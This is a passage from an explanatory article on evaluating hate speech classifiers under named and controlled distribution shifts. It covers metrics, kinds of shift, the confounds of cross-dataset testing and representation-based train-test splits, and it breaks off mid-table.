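# Testing whether hate speech classifiers generalise along controlled, named distribution shifts

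## Hate speech classifiers and the kinds of distribution shift

Hate speech attacks a person or group, or promotes hatred towards them, because of an aspect of their identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) takes this definition from the research it reviews. Social media companies have rules against hate speech but far more posts than people can read, so since the early 2010s researchers have built programs, called hate speech classifiers, that sort posts automatically. These classifiers have to work on posts unlike the ones they learned from, because new groups come under attack, new insults come into use and platforms rewrite their rules. A distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produced the later posts.

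### What a classifier takes in and returns

A classifier takes the text of a post and returns a label, in the simplest case "hateful" or "not hateful". Some datasets add a middle label, "offensive", for rude language that doesn't attack anyone for their identity. Most classifiers compute a score for each label, then apply a threshold to reach a decision, for example flagging every post whose "hateful" score is above 0.5.

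Nearly all hate speech classifiers learn from examples. Researchers collect posts, people label them, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its labels match the human labels. Some newer systems skip this training. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested current models in *To Jev or Not?*. Most of the models received a post, a question and a list of allowed answers, sometimes with a written definition of hate speech, and returned one answer with a score for each option.

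Hateful posts are rare, so labelling a random sample would waste most of the labellers' time. Dataset builders usually search for likely candidates instead. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (Züfle, Dankers and Titov, 2023) describes two typical cases. One is a Reddit dataset of 22,317 comments found by searching ten forums for hate keywords; annotators marked 23.5% of them as hateful. The other is HateXplain, which holds 20,148 posts filtered by keyword from Twitter and from Gab, a network with little moderation; 31% are labelled hateful and 29% offensive. Another method is to ask people to write posts that fool an existing classifier. In one dataset built this way, which Paschalides and colleagues call Dynamic, 55% of the test posts are hateful.

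For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from 21 September 2022 and had three trained annotators label each one under written guidelines. On average, 0.7% were hateful. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, though agreement is easier to reach when most tweets are plainly harmless.

### Why the label depends on a policy

*Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical training set of two posts. One compares immigrants to parasites and is labelled abusive, and the other reads "I love artists" and is labelled harmless. A new post, "Artists are parasites", shares its insult with the first and its target with the second, and two examples are not enough to tell which of these determines the label. With a few more examples, such as a harmless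 "I hate artists", most readers would guess "harmless". They would be right, but only because artists had never appeared in an abusive post.

The written policy in the puzzle forbids dehumanising comparisons aimed at people because of a protected characteristic, and it lists those characteristics. Profession is not on the list, so under this policy the post is insulting but not hateful. The label depends on three parts of the post together.

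| Post | Target | Protected characteristic | Hostile expression | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Artists are parasites" | artists | none | "are parasites" | not hateful |
| The same words about immigrants | immigrants | immigration status | "are parasites" | hateful |
| "I love artists" | artists | none | none | not hateful |
| A friend's daughter "is mixed race, I love it when she comes along" | the girl | race | none | not hateful |

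Even a post with all three parts can be harmless if its author rejects the insult, as in "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty". Calabrese, Ross and Lapata marked these parts in 3,535 posts to create the PLEAD dataset.

Policies differ, and so do the definitions behind research datasets. *xList-Hate* (2026) attributes part of the variation between datasets to differences in scope among legal, institutional and scholarly definitions. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy gives occupation some protection, but only when a post mentions it along with a protected characteristic, so an attack on artists of one nationality is a different case from an attack on artists in general. The Dynamic definition excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. HateDay's annotators counted political groups as targets, and one of their examples of hate is a German tweet meaning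 "Greens are vermin". The policy in the artists puzzle does not list political views, so under it the same tweet is only an insult.

Giving the model the policy helps less than one might hope. Paschalides and colleagues found that adding a dataset's own definition changed up to 28% of a model's predictions, but it significantly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in only 29% of comparisons and worsened it in as many. One likely reason is that language models already encode a notion of the task before they are given a definition. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine somewhat older models on datasets of toxic language and found that definitions, examples or automatic prompt tuning corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models had made without them. Supplying a definition from the wrong dataset moved the predictions towards that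 definition without lowering the models' stated confidence.

### Scoring a classifier

Researchers usually split a labelled dataset into a training set, which the classifier learns from, and a test set, which they score it on. When the split is random, both sets have much the same platforms, targets, insults and annotators. Yin and Zubiaga point out that the score estimates future performance only if future posts come from the same distribution.

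Take an invented test set of 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful.

| | Flagged as hateful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not hateful | 60 | 840 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 60 of 120, or 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.55. It is low if either precision or recall is low.

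The same calculation for the "not hateful" class gives an F1 of 0.94. Macro F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, here 0.74, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. Micro F1 pools the counts of all classes first. When each post gets one label, every mistake is a false alarm for one class and a miss for another, so pooled precision and pooled recall are equal and micro F1 equals accuracy. Here that is 900 correct labels out of 1,000, or 0.90. A program that never flags anything also reaches 0.90 on this test set, but its macro F1 is 0.47.

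ROC AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate (60 of 900 in the table) as the threshold changes.

The choice among these measures varies between studies and sometimes within one paper. Züfle and colleagues report the F1 of the hateful class for the Reddit data and macro F1 for HateXplain, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

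### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Write x for a post and y for its correct label. P(x) describes how often each kind of post turns up, P(y) is the share of each label, and P(y|x) is the probability that a given post has a given label. This last term expresses the labelling rule. The joint distribution of posts and labels factorises in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines the main kinds of shift according to which terms change between training and test and which stay the same.

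In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, a classifier trained on posts from 2019 might have to classify posts from 2020 that blame Asian people for Covid-19. The content of these posts is new, but the labelling rule is the same because the policy already covered ethnicity.

In prior shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. Hateful posts look as they did before, and so do harmless ones, but their proportions change. If the classifier from the table above were applied to 100,000 posts with HateDay's average share of hate, 0.7%, it would still catch 60% of the hateful posts (420 of 700) and still wrongly flag one harmless post in fifteen, which would now mean 6,620 false alarms. Precision would fall from 0.50 to 0.06 and F1 from 0.55 to 0.11, while recall and ROC AUC would not change. A real move from a keyword-built dataset to a random sample would change more than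 the prior, because hateful posts that contain the searched keywords are not typical of hateful posts in general.

In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same post can get a different label. Meta's rules provide a mild example. The February 2024 version listed "I don't like", said of a protected group, among the expressions of contempt that users must not post. The current version omits the phrase, although it still forbids expressions of contempt in general terms. Meta announced changes to its rules between the two versions, on 7 January 2025, according to *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. A classifier trained on the old labels would still flag posts that say "I don't like" of a protected group.

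In the cleanest case of concept shift, the posts stay the same and only the labelling rule changes. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) took PLEAD posts labelled "not hateful" and reviewed them under social media policies, which forbid threats and harassment against anyone, whether or not they belong to a protected group. Posts that threatened or derided people outside the protected groups therefore became violations.

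The three kinds of shift are less separate than their definitions suggest. González and colleagues note that a change in P(y) generally changes P(y|x) too. In the worked example, a flagged post had an even chance of being hateful in the test set and a 6% chance in the random sample, though nobody had changed the policy. This dependence arises only when the text leaves the label in doubt. If the text alone settles the label, P(y|x) stays at 0 or 1 whatever the mix of hateful and non-hateful posts.

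Many machine learning papers use "label shift" to mean prior shift, but *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) uses it to mean concept shift. That paper also uses "full shift" for cases where P(x) and P(y|x) change together, and "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without checking, that the training and test data differ.

### What makes a shift named and controlled

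A shift is named when the researcher knows and states which factor changed, for example that the test data contain target groups absent from training, rather than only that they come from a different dataset. To control the shift as well, the researcher can use the method of Hupkes and colleagues, who assign each example a property of interest, then use a rule based only on that property to place it in training or testing. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to recordings of road traffic, where the task is to predict how vehicles will move. One function counts the bystanders in each scene, meaning road users that do not affect the car in question. A splitting rule then holds out the 15% of scenes with the most bystanders. All scenes come from the same collection, so their format and quality stay fixed, and a random split of that collection provides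 the no-shift score for comparison.

For hate speech, the function might return the group that a post is about, and the rule might hold out every post about Pacific Islanders. Everything else should stay the same, including the platform, the period, the annotators and their guidelines, the kinds of expression, and the share of hateful posts. Züfle and colleagues keep the class shares equal in training and test because otherwise a lower score could come from either harder posts or a different balance of labels.

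Changing one factor while keeping everything else fixed is hard with naturally occurring posts, because certain targets and expressions tend to occur together. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* that comparisons to parasites are more common in attacks on immigrants than in attacks on women. Holding out the posts about immigrants may therefore remove most of the parasite comparisons from the training set too, so that a shift named for its target also changes the expressions.

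### Four sources of shift

How much a researcher can control depends on where the training and test data come from. The GenBench taxonomy, which Hupkes and colleagues used to classify generalisation tests in 449 papers on language processing, distinguishes four sources.

- Naturally occurring shifts lie between corpora that already exist, and the researcher controls neither the data nor the dividing line. Cross-dataset testing, which means training on one hate speech dataset and testing on another, is the standard example.
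- Partitioned natural corpora keep the existing posts but let the researcher draw the line. Züfle and colleagues re-split the Reddit and HateXplain posts by grouping them according to a model's internal representations and holding out whole groups.
- In generated shifts, one side is natural and the other is built for the purpose. HateCheck, a test set of 3,728 constructed posts in 29 functional tests such as threats, negation and counter-speech, plays this part for a classifier trained on ordinary posts.
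- In fully generated setups, both sides are built. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues used language models to write U-PLEAD, a training set of about 364,000 posts, and TARGET, a benchmark of eight tests whose posts contain expressions or combinations absent from U-PLEAD. The same benchmark counts as a generated shift for a classifier that learned only from the human-written posts in PLEAD.

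## Why a score on another dataset does not isolate generalisation

Cross-dataset testing became common around 2018, once there were enough hate speech datasets to train a classifier on one and score it on another. Yin and Zubiaga review the early results. In 2018 Gröndahl and colleagues trained several kinds of model on four datasets, and two of their neural networks lost more than 30 points of macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, when trained on one Twitter dataset and tested on another. Arango and colleagues found that two systems then considered the best available lost around 30 points. In 2019 Swamy and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text, across four datasets and found losses of 2 to 30 points.

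Some of the loss that Arango and colleagues measured came from inflated scores on the systems' original test data. The designers of one system had extracted features from the training and test posts together. The designers of the other had duplicated examples of the rarer class before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could appear in both the training and test sets. An inflated original score makes the drop larger even if the classifier does no worse on the new dataset.

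The early studies also disagreed about what makes a training set transfer well. Swamy and colleagues credited a large share of abusive posts. Wiegand and colleagues found that the two datasets with the fewest abusive posts transferred best, so they credited explicit abuse and less selective sampling instead. A classifier trained on a dataset built by Caselli and colleagues did better on HatEval, a collection of tweets about women and immigrants, than one trained on HatEval's own training data. They credited their dataset's careful annotation and size. Any two datasets differ in all these respects, so comparing whole datasets cannot test one explanation against another.

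### Newer models, same difficulty

In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) trained BERT on one dataset (the source) and tested it on another, running all six transfers among Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain. Davidson holds tweets that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. For comparison, they asked Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 (2024) whether each test post was hateful. They used ten wordings of the question, each with two example posts from outside the three datasets, and averaged the answers. LLaMA-3 got no training on the source dataset, so its score depends only on the test dataset.

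| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, AUC | LLaMA-3, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | HatEval | 0.704 | 0.799 |
| HateXplain | HatEval | 0.655 | 0.799 |
| HatEval | Davidson | 0.703 | 0.945 |
| HateXplain | Davidson | 0.612 | 0.945 |
| Davidson | HateXplain | 0.690 | 0.877 |
| HatEval | HateXplain | 0.669 | 0.877 |
| Mean | | 0.672 | 0.874 |

LLaMA-3's scores rule out the possibility that BERT did poorly because the test posts are too ambiguous for any model to rank. They don't show whether BERT met unfamiliar language or had learned a different idea of hate speech. LLaMA-3's own scores may not fully reflect generalisation either, because all three datasets were public before its release and may be in its pretraining data. Shubeli and colleagues could check this only for OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and found a third to three fifths of the test texts in that data. After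 they removed the matching texts from a fourth dataset, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo scored 0.870 on it, close to its mean of 0.873 on the original three. Overlap is therefore unlikely to explain most of its performance.

*xList-Hate* compares two ways of adapting a language model to a dataset, and which one generalises better depends on the training dataset. The first is fine-tuning, or further training on labelled posts. The second is a checklist, in which the model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it attacks a protected group or wishes harm on someone, and a small decision tree learns from the training dataset how to turn the answers into a label. The study used eight language models and three training datasets, and averaged each model's AUC over the datasets not used for training. Fine-tuning scored higher for all eight models when the training dataset was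 Measuring Hate Speech, a large collection of social media comments. The checklist scored higher for five of the eight when it was HateXplain, and for three when the training data came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

To allow for differences in difficulty, *xList-Hate* also divides each AUC on a foreign dataset by the AUC on the home dataset. The ratio often exceeds 100%. With Mistral 24B as the language model and HateXplain as the training data, the checklist had an AUC of 0.830 on HateXplain and 0.947 on HateCheck, a ratio of 114%. The decision tree is unlikely to have learned more about HateCheck than about the data it was fitted to. HateCheck's short, clear constructed sentences are probably easier to rank. A very low home score can also produce a high ratio. The highest average in the study, 194%, belongs to a fine-tuned DeBERTa model whose foreign scores were poor, but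 less poor than its home AUC of 0.149, which means that it ranked most pairs of posts in the wrong order.

A detector's score can also change from one dataset to another without any retraining. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran four detectors on four benchmarks in *PersonaHate*. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, reached an F1 of 85.3 on HateBenchSet, which consists of posts written by language models, and 55.5 on Measuring Hate Speech. Detoxify came last of the four on three benchmarks and first on Measuring Hate Speech. The ranking of detectors on one benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of their ranking on another.

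### Two terms in one drop

A short derivation shows why such results are hard to interpret. Write P for the process that produced the training dataset and Q for the one that produced the test dataset, and let f be a classifier that stays fixed throughout. For a post x, let r_P(x) be the expected loss of f if the label follows the training dataset's rule, and r_Q(x) the expected loss on the same post under the test dataset's rule. If a wrong label costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the average loss is the error rate. The average losses on the two datasets are

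R_P = Σ P(x) r_P(x) and R_Q = Σ Q(x) r_Q(x)

where the sums run over all possible posts. Adding and subtracting Σ Q(x) r_P(x) gives

R_Q − R_P = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] r_P(x) + Σ Q(x) [r_Q(x) − r_P(x)]

The first term is the effect of changing the posts while keeping the training rule. The second is the effect of then changing the rule on the new posts.

The split relies on three assumptions. The classifier and its threshold must be the same on both datasets. The score must be an average of losses on single posts, which is true of accuracy but not of F1 or AUC. The training rule must assign a label to every test post, including kinds of post that its annotators never saw. The ambiguity also affects F1 and AUC, but the algebra is different.

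A researcher measures R_P on the home test set and R_Q on the other dataset. Separating the two terms also requires Σ Q(x) r_P(x), the error rate that f would have on the new posts if annotators labelled them under the home guidelines. Ordinary cross-dataset testing doesn't include this relabelling, so it gives only the sum of the terms.

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of its home test posts correctly and 72% of 1,000 posts from another dataset. In one scenario, the home guidelines would give the opposite label to 200 of the 1,000 posts. Judged by the home guidelines, the classifier gets 880 posts right, made up of 180 of the 200 disputed posts and 700 of the other 800. Judged by the other dataset's labels, it gets only 20 of the disputed posts right, so the total falls to 720. Of the 18 points lost, 2 come from the different posts and 16 from the different guidelines. In a second scenario,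 the two sets of guidelines agree on every post and the classifier gets 280 posts wrong, so all 18 points come from the different posts. A paper would report 90% and 72% in both scenarios, so the scores alone don't show how much of the drop is a failure to generalise to new posts.

The terms can also have opposite signs. Easier posts can offset the loss from a change of rule, so a classifier whose score does not drop has not necessarily generalised. The split also depends on which posts are used to measure the change of rule. Using the training posts instead of the test posts gives different shares whenever disputed posts are more common in one dataset than in the other.

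Relabelling would not fully isolate generalisation, because the first term combines the effect of unfamiliar posts with that of difficult ones. A classifier may misjudge a sarcastic post even after seeing thousands like it. One could try to measure difficulty by training on the test dataset's own labels. When Shubeli and colleagues gave BERT 2,000 human labels from each test dataset, its mean AUC rose from 0.672 to 0.891, so BERT can rank these posts well. But those labels taught BERT both the new kinds of post and the new labelling rule, so we cannot tell how much of the drop or the recovery came from each.

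### When only the share of hateful posts changes

Some drops in score involve neither unfamiliar posts nor a new labelling rule. Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts, and both rates stay fixed while the share of hateful posts changes. In a test set of 1,000 posts, 400 of them hateful, it catches 320, misses 80 and raises 60 false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.82.

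*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, 0.29% of randomly drawn tweets in eight languages were hateful. In 100,000 posts with that share, the classifier catches 232 of the 290 hateful posts but wrongly flags 9,971 of the 99,710 harmless ones. Precision falls to 0.02 and F1 to 0.04.

| Share of hateful posts | Precision | F1, hateful class | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
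|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 0.29% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The share of hateful posts in the top row is close to that in the HatEval and HateXplain test sets of Shubeli and colleagues, both about 41%. The classifier is identical in all four rows, yet from the first row to the second its macro F1 falls by nine points while its accuracy rises. That drop in F1 is well within the range that Swamy and colleagues reported for BERT. To keep an F1 of 0.82 in the bottom row at the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 2,300, compared with one in ten in the top row.

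AUC avoids this problem because it is the probability that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half, so the sizes of the classes do not affect it. If the classifier above returns only "flag" or "don't flag", its AUC is (1 + 0.8 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.85 in every row.

AUC loses that protection when the posts within a class change. Hate speech is easier to separate from weather reports than from harmless posts full of swearing, so AUC can change a lot even if the share of hateful posts and the labelling rule stay the same. A new labelling rule also moves posts from one class to the other, which changes the makeup of both. And because AUC ignores the threshold, a classifier can rank the posts in a new dataset well even though the threshold chosen on the original dataset flags nearly all of them.

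### Merged labels and changed definitions

Davidson's annotators labelled tweets "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither", but most classifiers return only two labels, so every study that uses the data must decide what to do with the offensive tweets. Shubeli and colleagues count an offensive tweet as hateful if at least one annotator chose "hate speech", and discard the other offensive tweets. As a result, 69.8% of their hateful Davidson examples are tweets that the majority had called offensive, while their harmless class contains only tweets that the majority had labelled "neither". They acknowledge that their Davidson scores partly measure the detection of offensive language. LLaMA-3 may do so well on Davidson partly because the borderline tweets that would count as harmless have been removed.

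*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) merges the whole offensive category into "hate" for both Davidson and HateXplain. The two rules produce quite different datasets from the same source.

| | Shubeli and colleagues | Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, tweets kept | 8,904 | 24,783 |
| Davidson, share hateful | 53% | 83% |
| HateXplain, posts kept | 14,667 | 19,145 |
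| HateXplain, share hateful | 41% | 59% |

If a study counted HateXplain's offensive posts as harmless instead of merging them with the hateful posts, positive examples would make up 31% of the dataset. Dang and colleagues warn that merging the two classes is a simplification and may inflate apparent recall on some datasets. The label "trained on Davidson" also does not identify a training set, because a tweet that is rude but attacks nobody for their identity is a positive example if the study merges the offensive class with hate speech and absent if the study drops that class.

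Even within one study, the rule for turning annotators' votes into labels can differ between datasets. Shubeli and colleagues count an offensive tweet in the Davidson data as hateful if even one annotator voted for "hate speech". In HateXplain, three annotators chose among three labels, so a post with no majority also has one vote for hate speech, but Shubeli and colleagues count it as not hateful. LLaMA-3's mistakes on HateXplain look like those of a model with a broader definition of hate speech. Even among the labels it was most confident in, 35% disagreed with the human labels, and in 99% of these errors it labelled a harmless post hateful. A model that could not understand the posts would probably make mistakes in both directions.

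Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, kept posts and labels fixed and changed only the definition of hate speech in the prompt. They collected 20 definitions, most of them from the research literature, and broke them into components, such as the target, the traits under attack and the possible consequences. They then recombined these components in uniform wording. Three fairly small models classified 3,901 posts from each of three datasets. In each dataset, 68% of the posts were hateful, which rules out prior shift between the datasets.

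Adding or changing the definition of hate speech had sizeable and inconsistent effects. On HateCheck, adding the test set's own definition lowered Llama-3's macro F1 from 84.8 to 76.7 but raised Flan-T5's from 72.2 to 76.0. On the Dynamic dataset, whose posts people wrote to fool a classifier, Mistral scored 56.1 with no definition, 53.8 with the dataset's own definition, and 62.2 with one that listed protected traits, possible consequences and implicit forms of hate. A clause saying that attacks on a person's ideas or personality do not count cut Mistral's errors on harmless posts that resemble hate speech from 34.8% to 23.3%, but made it worse at recognising disguised hate.

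Some of this effect comes from how a definition is phrased rather than what it means. The definition that comes with Measuring Hate Speech has the same components as the basic definition of Melis and colleagues, yet Llama-3 scored 74.2 with the first and 70.7 with the second. Melis and colleagues also suspect that Llama-3 had seen HateCheck in pretraining, which would help explain its high score without any definition. Still, a cross-dataset difference of five or even eight points is no larger than what changing the prompt can produce with the same posts and labels.

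### What else differs between two datasets

Datasets also differ in ways that their label names do not reveal, starting with the search terms used to collect posts. When builders look for hateful posts by keyword, their choice of keywords determines which words turn up in both classes. BERT models trained on either of two datasets built with similar terms, Founta and Zampieri, did well on the other, which Swamy and colleagues attributed to the shared terms. When the terms differ, a common word can be a sign of hate in one dataset and neutral in another.

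Even within a single dataset, HatEval, tweets with certain hashtags or terms were labelled hateful at different rates in the official training and test sets. Shubeli and colleagues took a BERT model trained on the Davidson dataset and adapted it to HatEval using LLaMA-3's labels and 2,000 human labels from the official training set. The adapted model had an AUC of 0.871 on tweets they had held out from that set and 0.657 on the official test set.

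Vocabulary, post length and the events people discuss differ between platforms and periods. The datasets in the review by Yin and Zubiaga come from Twitter, Facebook, Wikipedia discussions and newspaper comment sections, among other places. Datasets also differ in who wrote the posts. If a few accounts wrote most of the hateful posts in the training dataset, a classifier can score well on that dataset by recognising their style, but it will lose that advantage on any dataset with other authors, including one from the same platform and year.

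Datasets also differ in their mix of targets. Within HateBenchSet, Llama Guard 3's F1 was 89.6 for posts about religion and 78.3 for posts about sexuality. A benchmark with more posts about sexuality would give it a lower score for that reason alone.

Finally, some datasets rely on experts and others on crowdworkers, and annotators differ even when they follow the same instructions. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues gave one set of guidelines to 12 teams of three trained annotators. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish tweets to 0.65 for Turkish ones. Such differences belong to the second term of the decomposition, although the written rule is the same.

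### Testing on a representative sample

Someone who runs a platform, though, may not care why a classifier fails, only how many hateful posts it will catch and how many harmless ones it will flag. A random sample of the platform's own posts, labelled under its own policy, lets them measure both directly because it has the right share of hateful posts, the right mix of topics and the right labelling rule. For this purpose, the confounds above are part of what the test is supposed to measure.

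Tonneau and colleagues ran the largest such test. They drew 540,000 tweets, covering eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries, from all those posted in a 24-hour period beginning on 21 September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time, and the first author then reviewed every tweet that any of them had called hateful. The 0.29% average comes from the random samples of 30,000 tweets per language, in which 706 of 240,000 tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French.

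The earlier HateDay study reported 0.7% for the same day, but it counted political groups as targets. The newer audit's definition does not list them, so part of the gap probably comes from the difference in definitions. The samples also differ.

No model could classify the tweets reliably. GPT-5.1, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, was given a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no on each tweet. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but only by flagging so many others that its precision was very low. This is probably because only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, as the prevalence table shows, so even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Some of the false alarms may also reflect a difference in definitions. The prompt listed age, disability and serious disease as protected traits, which the audit's summary of its annotators'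 definition does not name, and it told the model to count subtle animosity.

For models that return a score, Tonneau and colleagues used average precision, which is the precision averaged over the ranks at which hateful tweets appear. A random ordering would have an average precision about equal to the share of hateful tweets. They tested the most downloaded open classifiers for each language and Perspective, a commercial toxicity scorer from Google, and kept the best one.

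| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 |

Perspective was the best in all eight languages. The values are low in absolute terms, but in English 0.11 is more than 50 times what a random ordering would achieve, while in Turkish 0.02 is only about four times. Across languages, roughly half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of tweets that the models scored highest. On these averages, about one in 22 of those top-scored tweets would be hateful. That is too few for automatic removal, but having people review them is far more efficient than reading tweets at random, and Tonneau and colleagues recommend using the models this way.

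The audit also found that, on average across languages, 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores were offensive but attacked no protected group. Other mistakes were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. These findings do not explain the errors. A classifier may flag rude tweets because it can't tell an insult from an attack on someone's identity, or because its training labels merged the two, as Dang and colleagues do. In the first case it needs better examples, but in the second it has correctly learned the rule behind its labels.

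Even as a measure of performance in deployment, the result applies only to one platform, one day and one policy, and it depends on what the sample represents. Two thirds of the hateful tweets received no likes, replies or reposts in their first ten minutes, and 11% of them accounted for 80% of the early engagement with hate. Tonneau and colleagues therefore drew a second sample in proportion to engagement, to represent the tweets people see rather than the tweets people write. A classifier could do well on one sample and badly on the other.

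Because hateful tweets are rare, the scores are also imprecise. With 58 hateful English tweets, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and with 32 Portuguese ones about 14. The margins widen quickly for particular kinds of attack. The Indonesian sample has 37 hateful tweets for all groups and all types of expression combined. A classifier that had never learned to recognise dehumanising comparisons aimed at disabled people could score well on this sample, which may not contain any.

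## Harder train-test splits found in a model's internal representations

Testing within one dataset avoids many confounds of cross-dataset testing. Züfle and colleagues used a model's internal representations to decide which posts in a dataset to hold out, then trained a new classifier on the rest. The method needs no annotation beyond the labels, which helps because many datasets don't record who wrote a post or which group it is about.

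### From posts to clusters

Züfle and colleagues set aside a random 10% of the dataset for later checks, then fine-tuned each of four language models on the remaining posts. The models were BERT-base, the smaller BERT-medium, HateBERT (a BERT with extra training on abusive Reddit posts) and RoBERTa, which has a similar design to BERT but was trained on more than ten times as much text.

For each post they then extracted the model's hidden representation, a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base) that the model computes between reading the text and predicting the label. Posts that the model treats alike have similar lists, so each post can be pictured as a point in space with similar posts nearby.

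Distances between points become less informative when each point has hundreds of coordinates, so Züfle and colleagues also tried using 10, 50 or 200. They reduced the number either with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together, or with a bottleneck, a narrow extra layer that forces the model to compress the information relevant to the label into a few coordinates during fine-tuning.

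The k-means algorithm then sorts the points into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points (the centroid) and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Each cluster goes to either the training or the test set. The test set must contain 10% of the data, and both sets must have the same class shares.

Züfle and colleagues wrote two rules for assigning the clusters. One, Subset-Sum-Split, searches for a combination of whole clusters whose class counts add up to what the test set needs. If no combination fits exactly, posts from another cluster make up the shortfall.

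Closest-Split takes the test set from one region of the representation space. It starts with the cluster farthest from all the others and keeps adding the nearest remaining cluster while the test set has room. It then fills the remaining places with single posts close to the chosen centroids. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Both rules try every number of clusters k from 3 to 50 and keep the clustering that comes closest to filling the test set with whole clusters.

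An invented dataset has 1,000 posts, 200 of them hateful. The test set needs 20 hateful and 80 harmless posts. In this example, the representations have only two dimensions, so the direction of a centroid is an angle, and k-means finds six clusters.

| Cluster | Direction | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20° | 8 | 50 |
| B | 0° | 10 | 300 |
| C | 20° | 25 | 340 |
| D | 40° | 130 | 20 |
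| E | 75° | 12 | 30 |
| F | 100° | 15 | 60 |

Subset-Sum-Split picks clusters A and E, which together contain exactly 20 hateful and 80 harmless posts. The two clusters lie 95° apart, and each has neighbours in the training set.

Closest-Split starts with F, the most remote cluster. Adding its nearest neighbour, E, would bring the test set to 117 posts, which is too many. The rule instead keeps F's 75 posts and adds the 5 hateful and 20 harmless posts closest to F's centroid, most of them probably from E. The test set occupies a single region at the edge of the space, and the training set contains little that resembles it.

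### What stays fixed

Both sides of such a split come from one collection, so they share search terms, annotation guidelines and a pool of annotators. Equal class shares rule out prior shift. When the performance drop is decomposed in the same way as a cross-dataset drop, the part due to a changed labelling rule should be close to zero, which leaves the part due to different posts.

HateXplain as a whole is 54% Twitter and 46% Gab, but the mix may differ between researchers' splits. In the master's thesis behind the paper, Züfle reports a HateBERT split whose test set is 75% Gab.

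The labelling rule may also differ slightly between the training and test sets. Züfle and colleagues classify the result as covariate shift, which strictly requires that a post's assignment to training or test depend only on its text. Here it also depends on the label, because they clustered representations from a model fine-tuned on the same posts. Fine-tuning pulls posts with the same label together, so a post with a mistaken or debatable label may end up between the classes. If that area goes to the test set, the labels there follow the text less closely than in training.

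### How far the scores fall

On random splits of the Reddit data, all four models reached an F1 of about 82% for the hateful class. Under Closest-Split, most scores were between 0 and 25%. Accuracy fell less, from 91% to between 65% and 75%, but that is below the 76.5% a program would reach by never flagging anything. Subset-Sum-Split also lowered most F1 scores, though the size of the drop depended heavily on where k-means placed its first centres. One of the RoBERTa splits was easier than a random one.

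On HateXplain's three classes, random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 33%. Subset-Sum-Split lowered the models' macro F1 by around 15 points and Closest-Split by around 36. The third column below gives macro F1 scores, in percent, for the hardest variant, which used a 50-number bottleneck.

| Model | Random split | Closest-Split | Trained on Closest-Split, tested on independent posts |
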